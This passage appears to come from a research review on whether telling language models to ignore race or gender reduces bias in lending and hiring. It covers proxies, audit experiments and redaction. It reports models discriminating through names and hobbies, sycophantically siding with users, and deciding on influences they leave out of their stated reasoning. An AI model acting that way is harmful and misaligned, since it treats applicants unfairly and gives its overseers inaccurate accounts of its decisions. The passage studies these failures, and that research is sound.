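Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models to disregard the candidate's name as well as gender, because the name revealed the gender. Most instructions to ignore race mention race but not the names, addresses, colleges and hobbies from which a model can infer it. These features are called proxies because they carry information about a protected attribute, though they aren't protected themselves.

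Proxies matter most when the protected attribute is missing. As Bowen and colleagues note, US mortgage lenders collect applicants' race for later analysis but are not allowed to use it in the decision. A language model helping with a real application would probably see the applicant's name and address but not their race. Whether telling the model to ignore race helps then depends on how it uses the name and address.

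### Capacity and use

Calling zip code a proxy for race in lending can mean that people's race can be guessed from where they live, or that a lender's model relies on zip code in place of race. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, separates these meanings. A feature's capacity is how accurately someone could infer the protected attribute from it. Proxy use means that the feature's value helps produce the decision. Both are matters of degree, and Tschantz thinks "proxy discrimination" generally requires both.

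A feature can reveal a protected attribute without a system using that information. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, give the example of face photographs. An algorithm could probably predict people's skin colour from them, but not every system built on those photographs uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

Capacity can be measured in several ways, and they can disagree. Suppose 200 of 1,000 loan applicants are Black, and consider two features of their applications (all numbers invented):

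| Feature | Applicants who have it | Of these, Black | Bayes factor | Correlation with being Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended a historically Black college | 10 | 9 | 36 | 0.18 |
| Lives in a particular postcode | 100 | 60 | 6 | 0.33 |

The Bayes factor is the odds that an applicant with the feature is Black, divided by the odds for the whole pool. For the college, that is (9/1) / (200/800) = 36. The postcode has the higher correlation because it is informative about more applicants, but the college is much stronger evidence about the few who mention it.

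Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, argues that an auditor should look at a feature's most revealing value rather than its average association, because one revealing value is enough for a model to treat some people differently. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, prefers the Bayes factor, which measures how much a value raises the odds that someone belongs to a group, to a fixed cut-off such as "95% of people with this feature belong to the group". Reaching 95% takes a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the pool and about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, so a fixed cut-off would miss most proxies for small minorities.

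Measuring how much a model uses a feature requires an experiment. Tschantz writes Pr[Ŷ = y | P = p] for the probability of decision y among people whose feature P has the value p, and Pr[Ŷ = y | do(P = p)] for the probability when someone sets P to p and leaves everything else alone. The two usually differ. For example, people who live in a poor postcode also tend to have lower incomes, so their approval rate reflects both postcode and income. Changing only the postcode on a fixed set of applications isolates its effect. Paired profiles isolate the effects of names, cities and colleges in the same way.

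### Reacting to race, or weighing something correlated with it

Suppose Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington apply for the same $334,000 mortgage, with the same income, debts and credit score. The model infers from their names that Walsh is white and Washington is Black, and offers them rates of 5.0% and 5.1%. Over 30 years, Washington would pay about $7,400 more in interest. Her name has no bearing on whether she will repay, so the model can only have reacted to what it inferred from the name. An instruction to ignore race applies directly here. If the model follows it, both women get the same rate, and the lender loses no information about whether they will repay.

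Now suppose the files no longer include names, and the model approves anyone whose monthly debts are at most 40% of their income. If 70% of the lender's white applicants and 50% of its Black applicants meet this standard, Black applicants' approval rate is 71% of white applicants', below the four-fifths threshold. Adding or changing the race in a file would not affect the decision. The model already ignores race, so instructing it to do so would not change the approval rates.

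The instruction "do not consider race" leaves unclear what the user wants a model to do when a name, place or college reveals race. A narrow reading changes nothing in these cases, while a broad one forbids using anything associated with race, including debts and income. A model that followed the broad reading would lend to people who can't afford the payments.

A single feature can also be both a legitimate predictor and a proxy for race. Suppose the model raises the interest rate by 25 basis points for a mostly Black postcode. It adds 15 because falling house prices there make the loan riskier, and 10 because it associates the area with Black residents. A model that followed the instruction to ignore race would keep the 15 and drop the 10, but the output shows only the total. A researcher could estimate the split by adding the local price history to every application. If the postcode then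 made no difference, the model had probably been using it as a stand-in for prices.

Some features predict an outcome only because they are associated with a protected attribute. In an example from Weerts and colleagues, women drive more safely than men on average, and a car insurer that can't ask about gender finds that part-time workers make fewer claims. Part-time work predicts claims only because more women work part-time. The insurer's model doesn't use gender directly, but it still picks up the effect of gender through part-time work, which the ban on using gender was meant to prevent. According to Sharma, the US Federal Reserve defines a proxy as a feature whose predictive power comes only from its association with the group. Income doesn't fit this definition, because it affects people's ability to repay a loan regardless of their race.

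### Experiments that changed only the proxy

The experiments in this table varied a proxy and kept the qualifications the same. Only the college experiment included an instruction to ignore race.

| Experiment | What changed | Instruction to ignore | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues, names | Black or white name on a mortgage application | No | With a Black name, approval 1.3 points lower and interest rates 10 basis points higher |
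| Bowen and colleagues, cities | City with the largest or smallest Black share in the state | No | Rates 6 basis points higher in the city with the larger share, no significant difference in approval |
| Karvonen and Marks, colleges | Alumni group of a historically Black or a mainly white university | Yes, four wordings | Historically Black universities favoured, by at most 7.6 points |
| *Small Changes, Big Impact*, all markers | Languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies | No | Chinese and white markers generally ranked above Malay and Indian ones |
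| *Small Changes, Big Impact*, languages only | One line listing languages | No | Chinese-associated languages favoured, by 0.8 to 13.3 points |

### Names and cities on mortgage applications

Bowen and colleagues used only names from a validated set that more than 80% of survey respondents perceived as Black or as white. GPT-4 Turbo treated applicants with Black and white names differently, by the equivalent of about 15 credit score points for approval and 8 points for the interest rate. When race was stated outright, the equivalents were about 120 and 30 points. As with stated race, the gap was larger for weaker applicants. At a credit score of 654, one standard deviation below the average, a Black name lowered the approval rate by 2.5 percentage points and raised the interest rate by 15 basis points.

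GPT-4 Turbo seems to use race less when it has to infer it from a name than when race is stated. Misread names probably don't explain the difference, unless the model reads names much less well than people do. If it mistook one name in five for a name of the other race, the gaps would be 60% of those for stated race, or about 5 points of approval and 21 basis points. The actual gaps were 1.3 points and 10 basis points. A line reading "Race: Black" may also attract more attention, since it suggests that someone thought the applicant's race was worth including.

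Bowen and colleagues didn't test the instruction "use no bias" on names. It might work even better there, since the gap is smaller, or it might not work at all if the model doesn't link the effect of a name to bias.

The city experiment compared the places with the highest and lowest Black share of the population among those with more than 50,000 residents in each state. In Georgia these are Stonecrest, which is 92.3% Black, and Alpharetta, which is 10.3% Black. In Montana they are Great Falls and Bozeman, at 1.2% and 0.6%. The difference was under 5 percentage points in twelve states, so in much of the country the city revealed almost nothing about race. This may be why the average effect was only 6 basis points.

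The cities also differ in other ways that matter to a lender, such as their housing markets. Bowen and colleagues held income, debts, property value and credit score constant, but GPT-4 Turbo might still treat a house in one city as safer collateral than a house of equal value in another. Comparing states would help to separate the effect of race from the effect of these other differences. If the model reacts to race, the interest-rate gap should be large in Georgia and close to zero in Montana.

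### How much of the gap remains when the model can't see race

The experiments above gave Black and white applicants the same finances. Real borrowers' finances differ, and the loans that Bowen and colleagues matched to Freddie Mac records show how much this matters. GPT-4 Turbo suggested a rate for each loan twice, once without race and once with the borrower's true race:

| Interest-rate gap between Black and white borrowers | Race withheld | Race stated |
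|---|---|---|
| On average | 30 basis points | 68 basis points |
| After accounting for credit score, debts and loan size relative to property value | 5.5 basis points | 43 basis points |

When race was withheld, GPT-4 Turbo still suggested interest rates 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers. The gap fell to 5.5 basis points among borrowers with similar finances, which could be due to chance (95% interval roughly −4 to +15). Real lenders show the same pattern, with a gap of 15 basis points on average and about 3 among similar borrowers.

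Even if an instruction made GPT-4 Turbo decide exactly as it would have without seeing race, the average gap would still be 30 basis points, down from 68. A bank that monitored only the average might conclude that the instruction had half failed, even though the remaining 30 points came from credit scores and debts.

Credit scores did predict who would fall behind, which bears on whether those 30 points are acceptable. About 10% of the borrowers missed a payment by more than 30 days, and a credit score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rate about 7 percentage points lower. Sharma notes that credit scores differ between demographic groups. A model told to ignore everything correlated with race would therefore have to discard the best predictor in the file. Lenders have nonetheless agreed to treat credit scores as acceptable. That agreement is a judgment about both fairness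 and usefulness, and a one-line instruction to ignore race doesn't convey it to a model.

### Colleges on anonymised résumés

To test whether a model picks up race from a college, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their IT résumés and added a line saying the candidate was an active member of a university's alumni tech network. The university was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mainly white (Georgetown or Emory). They chose universities of roughly similar standing in the same two cities, Washington and Atlanta. The prompt included the long text about Meta and one of the four instructions against discrimination.

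All four downloadable models tested favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions. So the instructions did not prevent a racial cue from affecting the decision, even when the file did not mention race. Like the experiment with names, this one had no run without an instruction for comparison.

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige, region or academic focus. Morehouse, unlike Emory, is a men's college, so it also signals gender. Since these models tended to favour women, the gender signal probably made the gap smaller.

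Their best evidence that race was responsible comes from activation editing, which changes a model's internal numerical states while it runs. They used a separate set of short scenarios to find the direction in those states that distinguishes Black people from white people. They then moved each model's states to the midpoint along that direction while it judged the résumés, and the preference for Howard and Morehouse mostly disappeared. If the models were responding to academic focus, an edit derived from other texts would be unlikely to have this effect. The result is weaker evidence against prestige as the explanation, because the same direction may include other things that a model associates with race.

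This does not show whether the models violated the instructions. They may have inferred that the candidate was Black and favoured them for it, which all the instructions forbid. They may also have favoured the candidate for belonging to a network that helps Black graduates get technology jobs, as some human recruiters would. An employer who wanted to rule out both would have to mention colleges in the instructions.

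### Languages and hobbies in Singapore

*Small Changes, Big Impact* tested much subtler cues on 18 models. It used 100 résumés, each written for a real Singapore job advertisement, and added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. These details suggested the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or white man or woman. One version for a Chinese man listed Mandarin, a robotics club and building computers, while one for a Malay woman listed Malay, traditional dance and performing at weddings. Each résumé had five versions for each of the eight groups and one version without the added section, for a total of 4,100. None included a name, and the prompts contained no instruction to ignore ethnicity or gender.

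When asked to classify the candidates, the models inferred ethnicity and gender from the cues very accurately. Their F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, were at least 0.925 for ethnicity and 0.911 for gender. The candidates' languages were almost enough on their own to reveal ethnicity. Without them, Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score fell from 0.97 to 0.13.

The models also treated the ethnic groups differently. They compared each résumé with a version that lacked the extra section, and a tie counted as half a win. In gender-balanced occupations, the Chinese versions won 64.8% of the time, the white ones 60.8%, the Malay ones 59.3% and the Indian ones 58.0%. Every rate was above 50%, so the models favored résumés with the extra section, but by an amount that depended on its contents. When the models scored each résumé separately, versions with male markers also ranked above those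 with female markers in all four ethnic groups.

A robotics club may suggest technical skill, so part of the Chinese-associated version's lead could be a preference for relevant experience. The researchers therefore repeated the head-to-head test on four models, keeping only the line about languages and using jobs that didn't require any particular language. The Chinese-associated version still won most often in all four. With GPT-5 mini it won 89% of the time, compared with about 76% for the least favoured language group. Listing more languages doesn't explain the lead, since the white candidates listed three and most of the Chinese ones only two.

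The model may favor Mandarin speakers because Mandarin is a useful skill, though one that correlates with ethnicity. About 74% of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so a recruiter might reasonably think that Mandarin would help with customers or colleagues even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. Tamil or Malay would help with fewer people. A more direct test would be to tell the model that all the work is in English and check whether the preference persists.

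Asking for a brief explanation before the verdict did not reliably narrow the gap between groups. In the head-to-head comparisons, the gap grew in nine models and shrank in nine. When the models scored candidates separately, it grew in ten and shrank in eight. The researchers also tried a sentence closer to a fairness instruction on four smaller models: "Identical candidates should receive identical scores." The average gap in how often each group got the top score fell only from 6.7 to 6.1 percentage points, and for Qwen3-8B it rose from 3.6 to 6.8. A model could follow this instruction exactly and still favour the Mandarin speaker, because the candidates as described aren't identical.

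Writing style can also be a proxy for a protected attribute. Karvonen and Marks cite evidence that language models infer demographic attributes from it, and *Small Changes, Big Impact* describes work by Rao and colleagues in which models rated Indian interview transcripts below British ones, and the differences were linked to features of the language. Style is harder to ignore than a hobby because it affects every sentence of an application and is also some evidence of how well the person communicates.

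### Naming the proxies in the instruction

An instruction can also list proxies for the model to ignore, but the evidence so far concerns names and isn't encouraging. Hoffstedde and colleagues' instruction to disregard the name barely reduced the gender gap, and Huijzer and Chen's best instruction, which also covered names, left most of the gap in place. Neither study tested the same instruction with and without the mention of names, so they don't show whether mentioning names helped.

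Names should be the easiest proxy for a model to ignore, because they are short, easy to identify and irrelevant to the decision. Other proxies raise two difficulties that better-worded instructions may not solve.

A list of features to ignore may have to be very long. Weerts and colleagues point out that features may reveal a protected characteristic only in combination. In the Singapore résumés, for example, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 at identifying gender when only languages were listed, no better than with no cues. Adding activities raised the score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. A model told to ignore hobbies would therefore still have most of the information it needs to guess a candidate's gender. Tschantz warns that an auditor with enough ways to measure association could call almost any feature a proxy.

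The other difficulty is that a model that obeys loses useful information. Ignoring a college means ignoring what the candidate studied there and how demanding the course was. If the model ignores languages, an employer who needs a translator could miss one. In Sharma's lending example, the length of an applicant's credit history helps to predict repayment, but it also reveals age, because nobody aged 25 has a 30-year history. Removing it protects older and younger applicants but makes the predictions worse.

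Sharma proposes trimming the feature instead of removing it. If a lender records every history above 15 years as "15 or more", the model can still distinguish an applicant with 2 years from one with 12, but not a 50-year-old from a 70-year-old. Sharma developed this idea for conventional statistical models and tested more elaborate adjustments on synthetic and public data. Those adjustments kept some of the predictive value that removal would have lost. A lender could apply the simple version to a prompt by changing one line of the application.

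An instruction could also permit some uses of a fact and forbid others, like a judge's limiting instruction to a jury. For example, a lender could tell the model to use the postcode only to assess the property's value, not to draw conclusions about the borrower. This is more precise than "ignore race", but it assumes that a model can use a fact for one purpose and disregard it for another. To test this, researchers would need to compare at least four versions of the prompt: no instruction, "ignore race", "ignore race and postcode", and the limiting instruction. They would need to measure both the gap between groups and how well the decisions predict repayment.

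### How US law treats proxies

If a model infers from a name that an applicant is Black and charges her more, it has treated her differently because of her race, which resembles disparate treatment in US law. If it turns down more Black applicants because more of them have high debts, the possible claim is disparate impact. Lenders can still judge people's ability to repay where groups differ, but if challenged, they have to show that the standard is worth its unequal effect.

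The same distinction applies to hiring. A rejected white candidate could complain of disparate treatment if a model favors Howard graduates because it infers that they are Black. If the model favors them for a skill that Howard teaches well, the employer has used a neutral criterion and may have to justify its effects.

It is less certain that a court would call the name example disparate treatment. Weerts and colleagues (2024) describe US disparate treatment as requiring either intentional discrimination or a rule that explicitly classifies people by a protected characteristic. On this view, a lender that removed race from the file and didn't use names in order to disadvantage anyone would usually not be committing disparate treatment, even if its model reacted to the names. On Sharma's broader view, a lending model's use of surnames or zip codes could arguably be disparate treatment because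 these features can carry the same information as race.

An instruction to ignore race might help such a lender show that it didn't intend to discriminate, though this is an inference from the doctrine, and neither account reports a court saying so. It would do little against a claim of disparate impact, which concerns effects rather than intentions. In lending, companies also search for less discriminatory alternatives, which are models that narrow the gap between groups. According to Sharma, some argue that a lender need not adopt an alternative that fails its business objective, for example because it predicts repayment less well. If a prompt narrowed the gap and still met the lender's business objective, the lender would find it hard to reject the prompt on those grounds.

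European Union law is stricter about some proxies. Its counterpart to disparate treatment, direct discrimination, requires no intent and allows very few justifications. In the *Dekker* case, the EU's Court of Justice found that a decision based on pregnancy inherently discriminates on grounds of sex, because pregnancy and sex are inextricably linked. Few names or postcodes are tied to race that closely, so many proxies would fall under the more flexible rules on indirect discrimination.

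These are scholars' and practitioners' accounts of general doctrine. They don't determine which claims a US agency will pursue, and agencies can change their priorities without a new statute. A lender or employer needs the current rules for its own field, and even those may not specify how strong an association makes a feature a proxy. Sharma reports that lenders have complained that regulators give them no concrete guidance on this, and that many keep green, yellow and red lists of variables instead. To make such a list, a lender has to know in advance which variables the model will use, but a language model that reads a résumé or covering letter could use any word in it as a variable.

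## Overcorrection and gaps that already favour the protected group

All seven models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Black candidates when the prompt included the long text about Meta, although every prompt told them not to discriminate. The instructions may have overcorrected a preference for white candidates, or the models may have favoured Black candidates even without them. Karvonen and Marks didn't run the prompt without an instruction, so we can't tell which from their data.

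Researchers use "overcorrection" for three different findings:

- An instruction reverses a gap, so that a model which favoured men now favours women.
- A model favours women or Black candidates before anyone gives it an instruction, perhaps because of its training.
- A model warned about bias gives wrong answers to questions that the facts clearly settle.

An employer would respond differently to each. Rewording the instruction may fix a reversal, but dropping it won't remove a preference the model already had. Wrong answers may not show up in the gap between groups.

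### A scholarship decision that changed sides

Christian and Mazor report reversals in some of their 65 scenarios, including a scholarship decision. By default, GPT-4.1 favoured men within all four racial groups, by an average of 0.67 log odds. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95. Qwen2.5-7B shifted in the opposite direction, from favouring women by 0.22 by default to favouring men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate.

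If a woman's chance of the scholarship stayed at 50%, an otherwise identical man's chance would fall from 66% to 12% with GPT-4.1 and rise from 45% to 77% with Qwen.

It isn't clear that either model was compensating for a bias. Under the "if you didn't know" instruction, GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blinded answers by an average of 9.24 log odds, and a shift that large could easily reverse a gap of 0.67 by accident. The original gap is also uncertain, at only 2.3 times its standard error. Christian and Mazor report reversals in "a subset of cases" but give no count. With 65 scenarios, two models and several instructions, a few reversals would probably occur by chance.

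Their experiment on sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user, provides a better example. They described 60 disputes between two people and varied which of them was the user. GPT-4.1's log odds of supporting a position were 9.34 higher when it was the user's own. When the user asked it not to be sycophantic or biased in their favour, the gap became −5.94, so GPT-4.1 sided against the user on average. Asking it to ignore who the user was, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced the gap without reversing it. Qwen still strongly favoured the user under all three instructions.

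No such reversal of an average is well established for race or gender. In Bowen and colleagues' mortgage experiment, the instruction "use no bias" closed the approval gap without reversing it. Tamkin and colleagues' average score stayed positive, and Hoffstedde and colleagues' models still scored women higher. Christian and Mazor's own two models still favoured Black people on average under all three short instructions. Nguyen and Tan's BiasScore and Huijzer and Chen's gap can't show a reversal because neither measure shows which group is favoured.

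*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* reports that under one prompt meant to reduce bias, LLaMA 13B was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. But women were already 14.46% more likely to be hired across all models, so the prompt may have strengthened an existing preference. For race and gender, the only clear evidence that an instruction caused a reversal therefore comes from one scholarship scenario, where it happened once in each of two models.

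### Wrong answers where the facts are clear

*Evaluating and Mitigating Social Bias for Large Language Models in Open-ended Settings* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2024) applies the term "over-correction" to a loss of accuracy. It uses BBQ, a large set of questions about stereotypes. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi with an app, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. Without more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Another version adds that the grandson was struggling with the app, so the right answer is the grandson.

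According to Liu and colleagues, researchers have mostly designed and tested debiasing prompts on the first type of question, where "unknown" is correct. Models given these prompts often answer "unknown" to the second type as well, including ones they previously answered correctly.

BBQ's bias score can hide this. For questions with a clear answer, the score is

2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers other than "unknown") − 1.

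Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 90 out of 100 clear questions and gives five stereotyped answers among the other ten. Its score is 2 × 5/10 − 1 = 0, which looks unbiased, although at least 90 answers are wrong. For ambiguous questions, the formula also multiplies by the share of wrong answers, so a model that always says "unknown" scores zero there too, and the problem shows up only in its accuracy on the clear questions.

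Liu and colleagues use a prompt with worked examples to make the model first check whether the text answers the question, and then reason accordingly. They report bias scores near zero and accuracy near 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The damage is therefore avoidable, at least on questions of this kind.

The equivalent in lending would be a model that approves an applicant who plainly can't repay, because a refusal might look discriminatory. GPT-4.1's shift towards "yes" when told to ignore race and gender could be an example, but Christian and Mazor's scenarios have no correct answers to check it against. A proper test would need applications with known outcomes, such as whether the borrower repaid.

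### Preferences that exist before any instruction

In the largest study of default preferences, Wang and colleagues tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates from government data on skills, education and experience. They made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not, all stated in words. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates. They describe a prompt containing the job's requirements, the two résumés and a request to answer "1" or "2", and mention no instruction to ignore race or gender.

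The two candidates in a pair also differed in their qualifications, so a regression had to separate the effects:

log (P(choose *i*) / P(choose *j*)) = the sum of each characteristic's weight × the difference between *i* and *j*.

Among the 20 models with alignment training, the stage that adapts a model to human norms and preferences, the regression weight for being female was 0.119, which corresponds to the 13% advantage for women mentioned earlier (e^0.119 ≈ 1.13). In 100 choices between a woman and an otherwise identical man, these models would pick the woman about 53 times. Being female had about the same effect as an extra year of education. The 8% advantage for Black candidates comes from the same regression, in which the models chose disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. All 20 models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates.

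Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 169 field experiments with human employers, in which Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants. Disabled applicants received 41% fewer than non-disabled applicants, and women received 4% more than men. The models reverse the human pattern for race, exaggerate it for gender and soften it for disability. Telling a model to ignore race, gender and age wouldn't address the disability penalty, which is the only one that remains.

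### What the matched pairs establish about training

Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, with one model in each pair from before alignment training and one from after. The two models share an architecture, so alignment training should account for most of the difference between them. The table converts the estimates into percentages and into the months of work experience that would have the same effect on the model's choice.

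| Group | Chosen more or less often, before → after | Equivalent work experience, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +2.6% → +13.5% | +3.3 → +3.8 months |
| Black candidates, compared with white | +1.9% → +10.1% | +2.4 → +2.9 months |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | −3.4% → −8.3% | −4.4 → −2.6 months |

The percentages support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that alignment training amplifies all three effects. In log odds, the advantages for women and for Black candidates each grew about fivefold.

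Before alignment training, the models chose almost at random and hardly responded to qualifications. Afterwards they responded more strongly to everything, and the weight on work experience more than quadrupled. Relative to experience, the preferences for women and Black candidates barely grew, and the penalty for disability shrank. Much of the amplification may therefore come from the models learning to do the task at all, rather than learning anything about race or gender. The figures from before training are rough because near-random choices are hard to model.

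The models in these pairs already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates before the training, so it enlarged an existing preference rather than pushing a gap past zero. Recent training text may contain so much writing by earlier chatbots that even the "before" models had picked up those chatbots' preferences, but this is speculation.

The comparison also can't show which part of the training mattered. In the public training data for Olmo-3, Wang and colleagues found 34% fewer safety examples advocating equal standing for disability than for gender, and 40% fewer than for race. That fits the weaker outcome for disabled candidates, but a causal test would require training the same model on a different mix of safety examples. All ten pairs come from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families, so they provide no direct evidence about GPT, Gemini or Claude.

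### Twenty-two gaps to none

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that models don't mention in their reasoning. They had a language model read 30 applications for each task and suggest features that might sway a decision. Another model wrote two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite. The researchers kept a feature if it changed decisions more often in one direction than the other and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

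They applied this to hiring, loans and university admissions. Across six models, they found 22 unmentioned gender effects, all favouring women. All 21 effects of race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. The effects were small, mostly 2 to 5 percentage points.

In one loan application, a janitor named Andre Thompson reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him when the application listed him as Caucasian, calling the income implausible for a janitor and raising the possibility of fraud. When the application listed him as African American, the model described the same income as strong and approved the loan.

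The count overstates how much independent evidence there is, because the method often tests the same preference in several ways, such as changing pronouns in one test and first names in another. Four of the 22 gender effects come from Claude Sonnet 4 on the hiring task alone. Counting each model once per task leaves 12 of 18 possible combinations for gender and 10 for race, and still none that favours men or white people. The count also leaves out every preference that a model acknowledged in its reasoning, and some of those could favour these groups.

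In their admissions prompt, Arcuschin and colleagues ask the model to consider "all relevant factors" and don't tell it to ignore any. They don't describe an instruction to ignore factors for hiring or loans either. But the hiring task reuses Karvonen and Marks's résumés and the job at Meta, so it is the most likely of the three to include such an instruction, carried over from their study.

They suggest that safety training may have overshot, but they call this a hypothesis and say they have no direct evidence for it. They propose testing it by comparing a model before and after the later training, or by checking whether the preference for women also appears in stereotypically male jobs. Wang and colleagues' data cover both. Their estimates imply that models choose women about 11% more often in the occupations with the fewest women and about 15% more often in those with the most, a difference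 that could be due to chance. So the preference isn't confined to jobs people associate with women, but the comparison before and after training only partly supports overshooting.

### Results in the other direction

Several models favour men or white applicants. In Bowen and colleagues' mortgage experiment, GPT-4 Turbo approved fewer Black applicants and charged them more. In Nguyen and Tan's study, Gemma 2B admitted more college applicants with white names than with Black ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names, and it favoured men by 1.9 percentage points. Ten of the other twelve models tested for gender favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.8 points, in Claude 3 Haiku.

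Two studies from 2025 found that the direction of the gender gap varied between models of similar age. *Who Gets the Callback?* had models choose between an equally qualified man and woman. Ministral picked the woman 1.4% of the time and Gemma 87.3%. Even a slight preference can decide nearly every choice between such candidates, which may explain these extreme figures. In *FAIRE*, GPT-4o ranked women's résumés higher, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked men's higher. But Haiku slightly favoured women when it scored résumés instead of ranking them.

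The wording of a job advertisement can also affect a model's recommendations. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models score how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Words such as "competitive" and "decisive" in the advertisement lowered women's scores, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of non-white candidates. But the models were rating how well the job suited the candidate, so a low score might reflect a prediction that the workplace would be unwelcoming.

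The table shows which group did better in each experiment. Only Karvonen and Marks clearly had an instruction in every prompt.

| Study | Task | Model | Signal | Favoured by race | Favoured by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 70 kinds of decision | Claude 2.0 | Stated | Non-white people | Women |
| Huijzer and Chen | Similar decisions | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | Stated or names | African Americans | Women |
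| Bowen and colleagues | Mortgages | GPT-4 Turbo | Stated or names | White applicants | No clear gap (stated) |
| Nguyen and Tan | Admissions | Gemma 2B | Names | White over Black applicants | Not tested |
| Nguyen and Tan | Hiring | LLaMA 3.2 3B | Names | Asian over white applicants | Not tested |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Phone interviews | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Names | White candidates | Men |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Phone interviews | Later models | Names | Black candidates or no clear gap | Women, in 10 of 12 |
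| Karvonen and Marks | IT interviews | Seven models | Names, pronouns | Black candidates | Mostly women |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Scoring Japanese résumés | Five models | Names | Not tested | Women, clearly in four |
| Wang and colleagues | Choosing one of two candidates | 20 aligned models | Stated | Black candidates, in 18 | Women, in all 20 |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Hiring, loans, admissions | Six models | Stated, names, pronouns | Minorities | Women |
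| *FAIRE* | Ranking résumés | GPT-4o | Names | Not included here | Women |
| *FAIRE* | Ranking résumés | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Names | Not included here | Men |
| *Who Gets the Callback?* | Choosing a man or a woman | Ministral | One man, one woman | Not tested | Men |
| *Who Gets the Callback?* | Choosing a man or a woman | Gemma | One man, one woman | Not tested | Women |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Hiring, lending, triage | Five recent models | Names | No clear gap | No clear gap |

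### What could explain the direction

Claude 2.0 already favoured women and non-white people in 2023. GPT-4 Turbo disfavoured Black mortgage applicants in 2024, and two Claude models ranked men higher after that. The table therefore doesn't show a simple shift from older models that favoured white men to newer ones that overcorrected.

The type of signal doesn't explain the direction of the gap either. Both when race is stated and when names imply it, models favour Black people in some experiments and white people in others.

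The task seems to matter more. GPT-3.5 favoured African Americans in Huijzer and Chen's study, but white applicants in Bowen and colleagues' mortgage study and white names in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. The researchers may have used different versions of the model, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it suggests that the same model can favour different groups in different tasks. Models can also differ on similar tasks, since Claude Sonnet 4 favoured minority applicants for loans.

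Training is still a plausible reason why so many recent models lean the same way. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports that a model's racial and gender gaps tend to go together, as they do for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and suggests that alignment training may shift both at once. Wang and colleagues' matched pairs are stronger evidence than this correlation, but they show only that training enlarges gaps. Why the models leaned towards women and Black candidates in the first place is still unexplained.

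Bias can also depend on the combination of race and gender. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe an audit of more than 360,000 randomised résumés, published in 2025, in which leading models scored Black men lower and Black women higher. These effects would partly cancel out in an average over all Black candidates. Wang and colleagues also tested for an effect specific to the combination, but found that the effects of race and gender were additive.

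### Telling a model not to favour disadvantaged groups

If a model already favours women, a warning against discriminating against women addresses the wrong problem and could widen the gap. Some instructions therefore forbid favouritism as well. Tamkin and colleagues' "illegal" wording forbids both and was one of the most effective on Claude 2.0, although its legal threat may explain that result. Their separate statement that the user doesn't support affirmative action was not among the three most effective.

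Other models responded less well. With Karvonen and Marks's Meta text, the average racial gap was only slightly smaller under a wording with the two-way ban than under a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. In Nguyen and Tan's tests, the statement about affirmative action made Gemma 2B reject everyone and made LLaMA admit many more college applicants without lowering its BiasScore.

None of these results shows that forbidding favouritism turned a gap against the disadvantaged group. But Christian and Mazor's sycophancy experiment gives reason for caution, because the only instruction that made GPT-4.1 overcorrect was also the only one that named the direction of the bias. Such an instruction doesn't specify how much to correct, and it may name the wrong direction. For example, a lender might tell GPT-4 Turbo not to favour Black applicants when the model was disfavouring them.

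A two-way ban avoids that mistake, since it doesn't depend on which group the model favours. To test whether it works better than a one-way warning, researchers would have to give both instructions to the same models, keep the rest of the prompt unchanged, and include a run with no instruction. They would also need to report the direction of the gap for each type of decision, since opposite gaps can cancel out in an average.

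## Withholding the attribute instead of forbidding its use

An instruction to ignore race leaves the applicant's race in the prompt and relies on the model to disregard it. The alternative is to keep that information out of the decision. An employer or lender can delete it from the file, let the model consult a fresh copy of itself that receives only a redacted file, or change the model's internal states as it runs so that they no longer distinguish racial groups.

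### Redaction

Redaction removes the attribute from the text before the model receives it. In one of Christian and Mazor's scenarios, a white male retired schoolteacher asks his insurer to pay for flood damage to his home. A program deletes "white male", replaces "he" and "his" with "they" and "their", and adjusts the verbs to match. In a real file, it would also have to remove the claimant's name and any phrase that indirectly reveals the attribute, such as "maternity leave".

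If two files differ only in race and gender, they are identical after redaction, so the model has no basis for treating the two people differently. No instruction to ignore those attributes can guarantee this. The model's answers can still vary at random. GPT-4.1's probabilities varied so much between identical requests that Christian and Mazor averaged the results of 50 calls for each prompt.

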